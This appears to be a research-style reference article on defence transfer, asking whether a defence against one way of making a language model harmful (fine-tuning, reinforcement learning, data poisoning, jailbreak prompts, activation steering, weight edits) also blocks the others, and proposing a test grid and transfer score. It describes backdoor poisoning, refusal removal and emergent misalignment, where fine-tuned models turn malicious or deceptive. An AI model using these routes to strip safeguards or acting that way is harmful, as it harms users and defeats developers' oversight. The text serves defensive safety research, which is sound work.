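# Defence transfer across attack routes: whether a defence that blocks one way of installing a behaviour also blocks others

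## What are the routes to installing a behaviour, and what does a defence against one of them do?

Before releasing a large language model, a program that continues text, its developer trains it to behave acceptably, for example by declining to help build a weapon. Other people can undo that training or add a bad behaviour, and developers sometimes do the same by accident. The attack route is the method used, which can be further training, a prompt, interference with the model's internal computation, or direct changes to the stored numbers that make up the model. Researchers mostly design and test a defence against a single route. Defence transfer is the extent to which that defence also lowers the success of attacks by another route. A defence is path-specific if it does little against other routes.

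### Weights, activations and the prompt

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Each layer of the network combines the previous layer's activations with its own weights to produce new ones, and the model repeats this process for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to something a person would recognise, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request.

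The prompt is all the text the model has as input when it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents that software has fetched, and the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions of whoever runs the service. A new prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights, so its effect ends when the text is removed.

Every route to installing a behaviour acts through the model's activations, because the model computes its output from them. This gives a weak reason to hope that a defence against one route will also block another, because two routes may produce the same output through quite different activations.

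### The routes, by what they change

Most of the research concerns training data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning pairs each prompt with a target answer, and each training step adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the target more probable. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys this route and illustrates it on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, with harmful examples mixed into an ordinary text-classification task. As the share of harmful examples grew, the model gave more harmful answers, but its accuracy on the ordinary task barely changed, so testing only that task would not have revealed the problem.

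Reinforcement learning needs no target answers. The model typically writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. An attacker therefore needs only prompts and a way of scoring. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning using equal compute. Reinforcement learning broke safety training more effectively and did less damage to the model's general ability. Defences that other groups had designed for supervised fine-tuning did little against it, which is a good reason to treat it as a separate route.

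An attacker who poisons data plants text where somebody else will collect it for training. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. This contradicts the assumption in earlier work that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

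Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when they poisoned a fine-tuning dataset to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In another of their experiments, the trigger switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

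The prompt route covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and in-context learning, where the model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a classification of attacks by the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Without that separation, a sentence on a fetched web page can act as a command, so the attacker need not be the user.

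Activation steering adds or removes a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing open models, classifies such attacks as "representation-space", separately from "weight-space" attacks such as fine-tuning. The two categories overlap, because an attacker can also remove a direction permanently by editing the weights.

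The remaining routes change the weights with little or no training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several that can impair safety, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). People use some of these simply to make a model smaller or cheaper to run. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has yet studied them adversarially alongside the training methods that aim at tamper resistance, so there is almost no evidence on transfer for this group.

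### Installing a behaviour and restoring one

An attack can give a model a new behaviour or bring back one that safety training had suppressed. Training a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, for example, adds a new behaviour. But if a model explains how to write a phishing email after a little fine-tuning, it probably gained that ability in pretraining, and the fine-tuning removed its tendency to refuse. NIST refers to this second case when it describes attackers who seek to "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities.

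*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports the argument of Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. This common picture makes restoring those capabilities look easy. The review contrasts safety fine-tuning with filtering the pretraining data so that the model does not acquire the capability.

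In practice, one attack can both weaken safe behaviour and strengthen harmful behaviour. Huang, Hu and colleagues measured both effects in Llama2-7B. Harmful fine-tuning raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on safety examples it had learned earlier, which they call forgetting. It also lowered the loss on harmful examples, including ones the model had not seen in fine-tuning, an effect they call "revitalization". Emergent misalignment, where broad harmful behaviour appears after a model learns from narrow bad examples, is even harder to classify.

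The evidence on transfer covers both installing a behaviour and restoring one that has been suppressed, and some experiments do both in sequence. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave, suppressed the misbehaviour with standard methods, then tried to reactivate it through further training. This last step used two kinds of data: the data that had originally caused the misbehaviour, and ordinary reasoning data with no harmful purpose.

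A defence that strengthens refusal works against restoring a suppressed behaviour, but there is no particular reason for it to stop someone from teaching the model a new one. A defence that removes knowledge leaves less to restore, but an attacker who has the missing knowledge can try to supply it.

### Who can use which route

NIST sorts attackers by four capabilities: control of some training data, query access to the model, control of outside resources that the model reads, and control of the model itself. The last category includes both attackers who fine-tune through a commercial service and attackers who have the weights. That category is too broad for studying transfer, because the two kinds of attacker face different defences.

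A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads data and gets access to a customised model that stays on the provider's servers. In their survey, Huang, Hu and colleagues assume that the customer controls only the data, while the provider can filter the data and choose the training algorithm and its settings. With reinforcement learning, the customer supplies prompts and a reward function, and the provider still runs the training. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) showed that at least one commercial service, Tinker, was vulnerable to harmful training of this kind.

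Anyone who holds a model's open weights can fine-tune, steer, edit, prune or merge it without going through a provider. They can also switch off any filter that came with the model, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. The developer cannot take the model back once copies are in circulation.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, through example answers | Fine-tuning customer, holder of open weights |
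| Reinforcement learning | Weights, through a scoring rule | Customer of a service that offers it, holder of open weights |
| Poisoned data | Weights, through text that others train on | Anyone who can publish on the web, a data contractor |
| Prompt | The text the model reads | Any user, or the author of a page the model reads |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | Holder of open weights |
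| Direct edits | Weights, with little or no training | Holder of open weights |

Companies can change the access they offer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Both kinds of access remain available elsewhere. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) reported that anyone could download the full weights or fine-tune the model on the company's Tinker platform.

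Many people who damage a model's safety do so by accident. Huang, Hu and colleagues think customers upload harmful examples without noticing more often than they do so deliberately. Even a dataset with nothing harmful in it can weaken refusals.

### Defences, by when they act and what they target

Before release, a developer can filter the pretraining data, train the model to refuse, harden it against later tampering, or use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. During fine-tuning, the provider can screen the customer's data, mix in safety examples or change the training objective. The provider can also repair the model afterwards. While the model runs, the operator can filter its inputs and outputs.

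Which attackers a defence can stop depends on when it is applied. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during and after fine-tuning depend on a provider who controls the process. Run-time filters depend on an operator who wants to keep them on. Only defences that the developer built into the model before release can still work against someone who holds open weights, and their benchmark focuses on these defences.

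Defences also differ in what they target. Some target the attack itself, such as a filter that recognises known jailbreaks or a method that simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to withstand it. Others target the model's internal representations, the activations it would need to produce a harmful answer. *Representation Noising* (2024), for example, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text carry little usable information. A third group targets the knowledge, by filtering it out of the training data or making the model unlearn it later. Hossain and colleagues draw a similar distinction between safeguards based on refusal and safeguards based on ignorance.

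A reasonable first guess is that attack-specific defences are the most path-specific and knowledge removal the least, but both have gaps that complicate this ranking. Casper and colleagues observe that each method of training against tampering uses only a narrow class of attacks, and that safeguards which look robust to some kinds of tampering can fail against others. For knowledge removal, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, finds that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It adds that developers can hardly be sure of having caught every harmful document in such large datasets.

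### The case for closing every route

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) explain why protecting a model against one route may achieve little. Their "Vulnerability Argument" is that a model is "fundamentally unsafe" if anyone can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves when prompted. Developers had put most of their effort into making models behave well under prompting, and a short run of fine-tuning could undo that work.

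They then define when a model is "immunised" against harmful fine-tuning. Let *f* measure how harmful the model's output is, and let φ be the highest level the defender will accept. Under strong resistance, *f* stays at or below φ after any number of harmful training steps. Weak resistance requires only that *f* stay there for a certain number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. The definition adds three conditions. Stability means the immunised model does harmless tasks about as well as before. Generalisation means it also resists harmful examples the defender never had, at least from the same domain and preferably from others. Trainability, which is optional, means it still learns harmless tasks at a normal pace. Without trainability, people would remove the defence to get ordinary work done.

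Resistance here covers learning a new harmful task as well as removing existing safeguards, so the framework applies to both installing and restoring a behaviour. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only to supervised fine-tuning and leaves out reinforcement learning and model editing. Its generalisation condition concerns datasets rather than routes, so a model could meet all four conditions and still be vulnerable to a prompt-based attack. The framework also assumes a model that is already safe under prompting, and they say no such model exists yet.

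A defence against either jailbreaks or fine-tuning is pointless if the other attack remains easy. Rosati and colleagues doubt that a single defence could realistically block every attack. Given how many ways there are to attack a language model, they call for "defense-in-depth", with several defences that each block some of the attacks.

The argument is strongest for an attacker who can pick any route. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest one available, so a defence that raises the cost of one route helps only if that route was the cheapest. Someone with open weights can use nearly every route, and at little cost. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that looks resistant when researchers count steps can still be cheap to break.

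Most people who use a model have far fewer options. Someone with only a chat window can only prompt the model, so a good defence against jailbreaks fully protects against that person, even if fine-tuning would defeat it. This holds as long as the weights stay private. Rosati and colleagues treat theft of a model as equivalent to open release, and a theft would make the other routes available again. The accidental case is even more favourable to the defender. A company that weakens a model's refusals while teaching it to sort invoices isn't trying to get around the defence, so one that works only during fine-tuning is enough.

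## How can transfer between routes be tested in both directions?

The design for testing transfer comes from research on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can alter a picture so that the network puts it in the wrong category. The standard defence, adversarial training, is to train the network on pictures altered in the same way. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) asked when a network trained to withstand one kind of alteration also withstands others.

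### The grid of defences and attacks

Kang and colleagues used five kinds of image alteration. Three change the pixel values and differ in what they limit: the largest change to any one value (L∞), the straight-line distance between the old and new image (L2), or the total size of all the changes (L1). The JPEG attack changes the image in its compressed form, and elastic distortion warps the picture by moving its pixels. Each kind came in six or seven sizes, making 32 attacks in total. They trained networks against each kind at a range of sizes, tested every network on all 32 attacks, and reported the accuracies in a grid with a row for each network and a column for each attack.

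Training a network against elastic distortion of size 4 or more generally made it more accurate on elastic distortion of that size, but less accurate on every other attack. So a defence can make a model more vulnerable to attacks its designer did not consider. Training against the other attacks, however, did protect networks against weak elastic distortion.

Testing each attack at a single size cannot show whether a defence failed to transfer or the second attack was simply stronger, because there is no natural way to say that elastic distortion of size 4 is "as strong as" an L2 change of size 600. Kang and colleagues tested a range of sizes and found that elastic training lowered accuracy on the other attacks at all of them, so a mismatch in strength cannot explain the result. They also showed that a badly chosen range can mislead. When they removed the small sizes of three attacks and the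 large sizes of the other two, L1 appeared to be the strongest pixel attack, and training against other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic distortion. Neither was true when all the sizes were included.

Their rule for choosing the range of attack strengths is easy to reuse. At the weakest setting, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered pictures. At the strongest, the attack should either cut accuracy substantially even after training against it, or alter the picture enough to confuse a person.

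A follow-up by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), turned each row of the grid into a score. The score is a network's accuracy under an attack, summed over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against that attack could achieve. As the size used in L∞ training increased from 4 to 16, the score on L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score on six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing only on L∞ attacks would therefore have favoured the network that did worse on average against the other six. *Position* (2024), a paper on making image classifiers resilient to attack, still found little understanding of which other attacks a given defence would generalise to.

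The grid can also be used for language models, but the tester has to decide at which stage to apply each defence. Kang and colleagues' attacks all alter the input to a trained network. With language models, fine-tuning happens before the model receives a question, whereas examples in the prompt and activation steering act while it answers.

### A score for transfer

The notation that follows is this reference's own. Let *S*(*D*, *r*) be the success rate of route *r* against a model with defence *D*, and let *S*(0, *r*) be its success rate with no defence. The share of the attack that the defence blocks is

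*B*(*D*, *r*) = 1 − *S*(*D*, *r*) / *S*(0, *r*).

A value of 1 means the defence stops the attack completely, 0 means it does nothing, and a negative value means it makes the attack easier. If *D* is a defence built for route *i*, its transfer to route *j* is

*T*(*i* → *j*) = *B*(*D*, *j*) / *B*(*D*, *i*).

Transfer near 1 means the defence works about as well on the other route as on the one it was designed for, while transfer near 0 means the defence is path-specific.

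In an invented example, fine-tuning an undefended model produces an unwanted behaviour 80% of the time, and in-context examples produce the same behaviour 40% of the time. One developer builds a defence against fine-tuning, and another builds one against in-context examples.

| Invented example | Fine-tuning success | In-context success | Share of fine-tuning blocked | Share of in-context blocked | Transfer to the other route |
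|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 40% | – | – | – |
| Defence built for fine-tuning | 10% | 36% | 0.875 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Defence built for in-context examples | 24% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

Transfer is specific to a defence and a direction, so the result in one direction can't be used to infer the result in the other. Someone who tested only the fine-tuning defence would conclude that the two routes are largely unrelated, while someone who tested only the in-context defence would conclude that protection transfers well. Each conclusion would be right for the defence tested but wrong for the pair of routes.

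The raw rates also matter because they show how likely an attack is to succeed under each defence. If attackers can choose either route, the in-context defence is better, because it leaves them a 24% chance of success, compared with 36% under the fine-tuning defence. If they can only fine-tune, the fine-tuning defence is clearly better (10% compared with 24%), and its poor transfer doesn't matter.

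The transfer ratio can mislead in several ways. Suppose the attack on route *j* is weak, succeeding on 4% of questions without a defence and 2% with one. The share blocked is 0.5, but in a test of 50 questions that is a difference of one question. The ratio can also be high when the defence fails on its own route. A defence that blocks 0.02 of route *i* and 0.06 of route *j* has a transfer of 3, though it does little on either route. Finally, a defence that makes both attacks succeed more often, by the same proportion, gets a perfect transfer of 1, because both shares blocked are negative and the signs cancel.

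Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero. For transfer, this means showing that the defence works on its own route before dividing by its effect there. The sign of that effect also needs checking, because an interval entirely below zero would pass too.

Some models also show the behaviour without any attack. If that happens on 4% of questions, and an attack raises it to 8%, a defence that fully cancels the attack scores only 0.5. The tester should therefore report the no-attack rate, and probably subtract it from both success rates before computing the share blocked. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, handle a similar problem in EMERGE, their benchmark for emergent misalignment. They divide the rise in a behaviour after fine-tuning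 by the largest rise possible from the original model's rate, and they also report the raw rates. The raw rates are needed because the original models already gave deceptive answers 46–70% of the time, so the normalised rise of 0.425 for Gemma-4-31B corresponds to somewhere around 13 to 23 percentage points.

Transfer can also be measured relative to the best defence for the target route, instead of the defence's success on its own route. Kang and colleagues' follow-up divided by the best result that any training against the target attack had achieved. The equivalent here would be to divide *B*(*D*, *j*) by the share of attacks that a defence built for *j* blocks. The two measures agree in the invented example only because both defences block 0.875 of attacks on their own route. They differ when a route is hard for any defence to block. If the best steering defence blocks 0.30 of steering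 attacks, a fine-tuning defence that blocks 0.27 of them does nearly as well, although dividing by its success on its own route makes its transfer look poor.

### One behaviour, scored one way

The tester first fixes one behaviour and one method for deciding whether an answer shows it. Another language model usually does the scoring, and small choices in how it does so have large effects. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misalignment, re-scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-off rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. If one group measured the undefended model by the harshest method and another measured the defended model by the mildest, the share blocked would be 0.71 even if the defence had no effect.

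*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests prompt attacks by putting the same hazardous requests to the same system with and without a jailbreak. It keeps the evaluators and grading criteria fixed, so that any change in the grade can be attributed to the jailbreak. A test across routes needs the same controls. The judge should probably also see only the final question and the answer, because the in-context route fills the prompt with bad examples, which might sway the judge's scores for that route alone.

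Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different model families and averaged the changes each one found, which avoids assuming that their scales match. Their results also show the risk of defining the behaviour too broadly. Most studies of emergent misalignment report only the share of misaligned answers to a short list of questions. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one of eight specific behaviours, about four times the difference expected from chance in the choice of test items. Two routes could therefore have the same broad misalignment rate while one produces deception and the other discrimination. A defence against deception would then seem not to transfer to the second route, when that route had produced no deception to block.

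### Matching the strength of the attacks

Each route has its own dial: the number of training steps or examples for fine-tuning, the number of examples in the prompt for in-context learning, and the size of the added vector for steering. The tester turns each dial on the undefended model until the routes succeed equally often, say at 30%, 50% and 70%, and keeps those settings for every defence. (The invented example breaks this rule, with fine-tuning at 80% and in-context examples at 40%. Part of the difference in transfer could come from the second attack being weaker and so easier to block.)

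Matching attacks that succeed nearly every time works poorly, because such an attack may be stronger than it needs to be. A defence could then halve the attack's strength without changing its success rate.

Some routes may never reach the chosen level. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues produced emergent misalignment at rates of 2–17% with in-context examples of bad medical or security advice, and at 0% with examples of insecure code. If a route reaches only 2–17%, the tester can match the routes only by lowering the others. The share blocked is undefined for a route at 0%, because the formula would divide by zero, so its entry in the grid should be blank.

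Two routes can also install a behaviour equally well but do very different amounts of damage to the model's general ability. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) wanted to compare models that had become equally harmful through supervised fine-tuning and through reinforcement learning. The supervised model was noticeably less harmful than the other if they stopped its training early, but it lost more of its general ability if they continued until the two matched. They chose to match the models on harmfulness, and acknowledge that the greater damage may partly reflect how the training ran.

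### Filling in every cell

Before measuring transfer, the tester confirms that each defence works on the route it was made for. This check can miss a failure if its questions are too unlike the attack's training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears when prompts resemble the training context. The check on a fine-tuning defence should include such prompts. Otherwise, it can overstate how well the defence works on its own route, making the denominator of the transfer ratio too large.

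The tester then tries every defence against every route. This is simple when the defence is built into the weights, because the tester can harden the model and then fine-tune, prompt or steer it. If the defence operates during fine-tuning, such as a change to the training objective, the tester first has to fine-tune the model with the defence active, and then prompt or steer the resulting model. Harmless data gives a cleaner test in that first run, because with harmful data the model would learn any harmful behaviour the defence fails to block, which would make the later prompt attack easier.

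Some cells in the transfer table are zero by construction. For example, a provider's filter on customers' fine-tuning data doesn't change the released model, so it can't block a behaviour installed by a prompt. Testing this is unnecessary, and the lack of transfer should not count as evidence that fine-tuning and prompting work differently inside the model.

A full grid can also suggest transfer that isn't there. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests seven defences against jailbreak prompts. The researchers ran an automated search for prompts that beat each defence, then scored the final 100 prompts from every search on every defence. Breach rates were high nearly everywhere, which people would normally read as transfer between defences, but the defence being scored accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the grid and the search that produced the prompts for only 0.7%. With one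 defence, a guard model, excluded, prompts worked about as well on the defence they were aimed at (0.717) as on the others (0.695). Four of the seven defences did not change what the search was attacking, so the search had nothing specific to adapt to. The grid comes from a single replicate on a weakly aligned model, but the pattern is still worth checking for in a grid of routes, because an in-context attack that is mostly blocked by every defence may just be fragile.

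### Sham defences and sham attacks

Any extra training changes a model, and some of that change may weaken attacks by accident. A sham defence controls for this by using the same number of training steps as the real defence, or the same amount of interference with the activations, but leaving out the ingredient that is supposed to block the attack. If the fine-tuning defence in the invented example consists of 1,000 steps on refusals, its sham would be 1,000 steps on ordinary conversation. If the sham blocks 0.10 of the in-context attack, as the real defence does, then the refusal training has shown no transfer to that attack.

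To prevent emergent misalignment, Nadaf removed a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. As a sham control, Nadaf removed the same number of random directions at the same layers. This had no effect on misalignment, so removing directions was not enough by itself to prevent it.

The attacks need sham controls as well. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, using the same settings and random seed. These control models showed almost no rise in misaligned behaviour. But when Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on harmless but odd data, the judge marked 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Good answers and strange answers to normal prompts are evidently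 different controls, and a careful tester would use both. For attacks through prompting, the sham is a prompt with the same number of harmless examples, and for steering it is a random vector of the same size.

### Measuring what the defence breaks

Without a measure of ability, a defence that breaks the model would appear to transfer perfectly to every route, because a model that can no longer write a sensible sentence will not give dangerous advice.

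Domingues and colleagues test general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and they flag any model whose average falls by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rises. Their most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.67 points, so part of its apparent misalignment may be a general loss of ability. They also discard incoherent answers before scoring, which is sensible but can leave a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set to score. For example, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points. Anyone testing defences should report how many answers they discarded in each cell.

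General benchmarks miss some of the damage a defence does. A model could block the in-context route by ignoring all examples in its prompt, but it would be useless for a customer who shows it three invoices and asks it to process a fourth. Similarly, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes that developers may train a system to recognise the form of a jailbreak and reject it even when the request inside is harmless. So each route needs its own test of legitimate use: learning a harmless pattern from examples, learning a harmless task by fine-tuning (the "trainability" that Rosati and colleagues describe), and responding to a harmless steering vector.

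### Seeds, questions and sample size

The random seed used in fine-tuning controls chance elements, for example the order of the training examples, so a different seed gives a different model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. Two models showed emergent misalignment with both seeds. Three more showed it with only one, so a study that used a single seed could have missed it in those three.

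The choice of seed can have a large effect on a defence score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. If the undefended run scored 0.82 and the defended run 0.73, a defence that does nothing would have a share blocked of 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 that the fine-tuning defence blocks on its second route in the invented example. Both the defence and the attack may involve training, so both need several seeds. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset, and acknowledge that their confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds.

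Asking each question many times does not help as much as it seems to. Ten answers to one question resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers to ten questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, sets out the standard correction, called the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the average number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. Take eight questions with 50 answers each, and suppose ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 25.5, and the 400 answers are worth about 16 independent ones. The remedy *GYROval* takes from Miller's work on evaluation statistics is to average the answers to each question first, and then compute the standard error across questions. It also cites a rule of thumb that such methods need around 50 groups to be reliable, so eight questions are too few even with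 the correction.

To estimate a confidence interval for the transfer ratio, the tester can ask the same questions on every route, then repeatedly draw a random sample of those questions with replacement and recompute the whole ratio each time. The interval comes from the spread of the results, and it will often be wide because the ratio contains four measured rates.

Testing three routes under seven conditions (a defence for each route, a sham for each defence, and no defence) gives a grid of 21 cells. With three attack strengths and five seeds, that becomes 315 measurements, 105 of which need their own fine-tuning run. This is practical on a small open model but takes a lot of compute on a large one, which may be partly why researchers so often test only one direction.

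### Attackers who respond to the defence

So far the attacks have been fixed in advance. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can give a very different result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, distinguishes two kinds of test that people often confuse. Testing with attacks withheld from the defence's developers shows whether the defence generalises across a declared range of attacks, while attacking again after seeing the defence shows whether it has only moved the weak point. The survey also finds that researchers test defences with different levels of access and different attack budgets, so the results don't support a general ranking. Every cell in a grid should therefore get the same budget for adapting the attack.

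Holding some attacks out of development is worthwhile even when attackers don't adapt to the defence. During the development of *CounterSteer* (2026), a defence that uses steering against instructions hidden in text the model reads, a rival configuration did better on the attacks used for development. The researchers rejected it after a test on held-out attacks showed that its lead came from being tuned to the development attacks.

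Replaying old attacks does not test how an attacker would respond to a defence, even if those attacks were adaptive when first written. *CounterSteer* reports on messages that teams had submitted, word for word, against two models under the same defence. A message that had succeeded against one model succeeded against the other in only 14.3% of cases (44 of 307). Attacks are often fitted to their target, so a recorded attack can fail on a defended model simply because the model has changed.

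Reusing an attack tuned on the undefended model is especially likely to mislead in tests of steering. If a fine-tuning defence has rearranged the activations, a steering vector computed on the undefended model may no longer work. The defence will then appear to transfer to steering until someone recomputes the vector on the defended model, which takes little effort. The same problem arises when testers reuse in-context examples or a learning rate chosen for the undefended model. I expect fixed attacks to overstate transfer in most cases. However, an adaptive attack can also defeat a defence on the route it was designed to block, and then there is no meaningful transfer ratio to report.

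### Has anyone filled the grid?

A search of preprints found no study that tests fine-tuning, in-context examples and steering as routes to the same behaviour, builds a defence against each route, and tries every defence on all three. TamperBench would supply part of such a study, since it includes attacks on weights and activations.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to supplying the attacks such a test needs. Its benchmark installs backdoors by poisoning data, editing weights, manipulating activations and planting faulty reasoning in the examples in a prompt. But the behaviours differ between routes. For instance, weight editing produces wrong sentiment labels, while the prompt route produces wrong answers to reasoning problems. Li, Huang and colleagues tested seven defences, but only against data poisoning. They found no public implementations of defences for the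 other three routes and left that work for later.

Their results also show why the undefended rates need careful checking. In the comparison of defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the undefended success rates for jailbreaking average 96.14% and are identical, attack by attack, to those the paper gives for a different task, misclassifying sentiment. Elsewhere, the paper's jailbreaking results for the same model average 84.24%, so the first set was probably copied by mistake. After further fine-tuning as a defence, the backdoors still worked 83.82% of the time, which means the defence blocked 13% of the attack by the first baseline and less than 1% by the second.

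Kabir and Tiganj come closer to a grid with a single behaviour. They made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests by three routes: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and abliteration, which edits the weights directly to remove the direction associated with refusal. All three routes produced harmfulness scores near the maximum of 5. They then tried two remedies on all the resulting models. One of these, restoring the original refusal direction, worked strongly on the abliterated models, partly on those from reinforcement learning, and essentially not at all on those from supervised fine-tuning. This remedy looks route-specific, which is unsurprising because it puts back exactly what abliteration removes. They did not build a corresponding remedy for supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test transfer in the other direction.

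The second remedy was a prompt asking the model to reflect on safety before answering. After reinforcement learning, it cut Qwen's harmfulness score from 5.00 to 1.00, the lowest possible, but after supervised fine-tuning it cut the score only from 4.8 to 4.1. In Llama, the drop was about the same for both methods, from 5.00 to 2.70 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning. The Llama results therefore don't support Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model with "negligible sensitivity" to reflection. They ran no repeats with other seeds, so it is hard to know whether the two model families really differ or one of the runs was unusual.

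## Do fine-tuning, examples in the prompt and activation steering produce the same behaviour?

If fine-tuning, examples in the prompt and steering all make a model harmful by strengthening the same activations, suppressing those activations should block all three. If each route works differently, the developer needs a separate defence for each one and can't be sure of having thought of every route. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, compares defending against each route separately to playing "whack-a-mole".

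Emergent misalignment is the best test case because researchers have produced it by all three routes. The harmful answers look alike, but the evidence that they share a single internal cause is mixed. That evidence is fairly good for models fine-tuned on similar kinds of bad advice, but much weaker for a cause shared by fine-tuning and prompting.

### The original finding and how researchers score it

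In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf, 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

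That control does not work in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, and found misalignment rates of 1.8–5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

The judge model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same rule to 30 answers to each of the eight questions. After fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice, four open models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. After fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields, the rate was below 0.5%.

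Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a stricter definition of misalignment on 44 prompts. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a wish for more power did not count. They also produced broad misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. Since a reward carries far less information than a written answer, they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

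### Examples in the prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put examples of bad answers on one narrow subject in the prompt, then asked harmless, unrelated questions. They tested Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models. With 16 examples, 1–24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples, and the effect sometimes appeared with only two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

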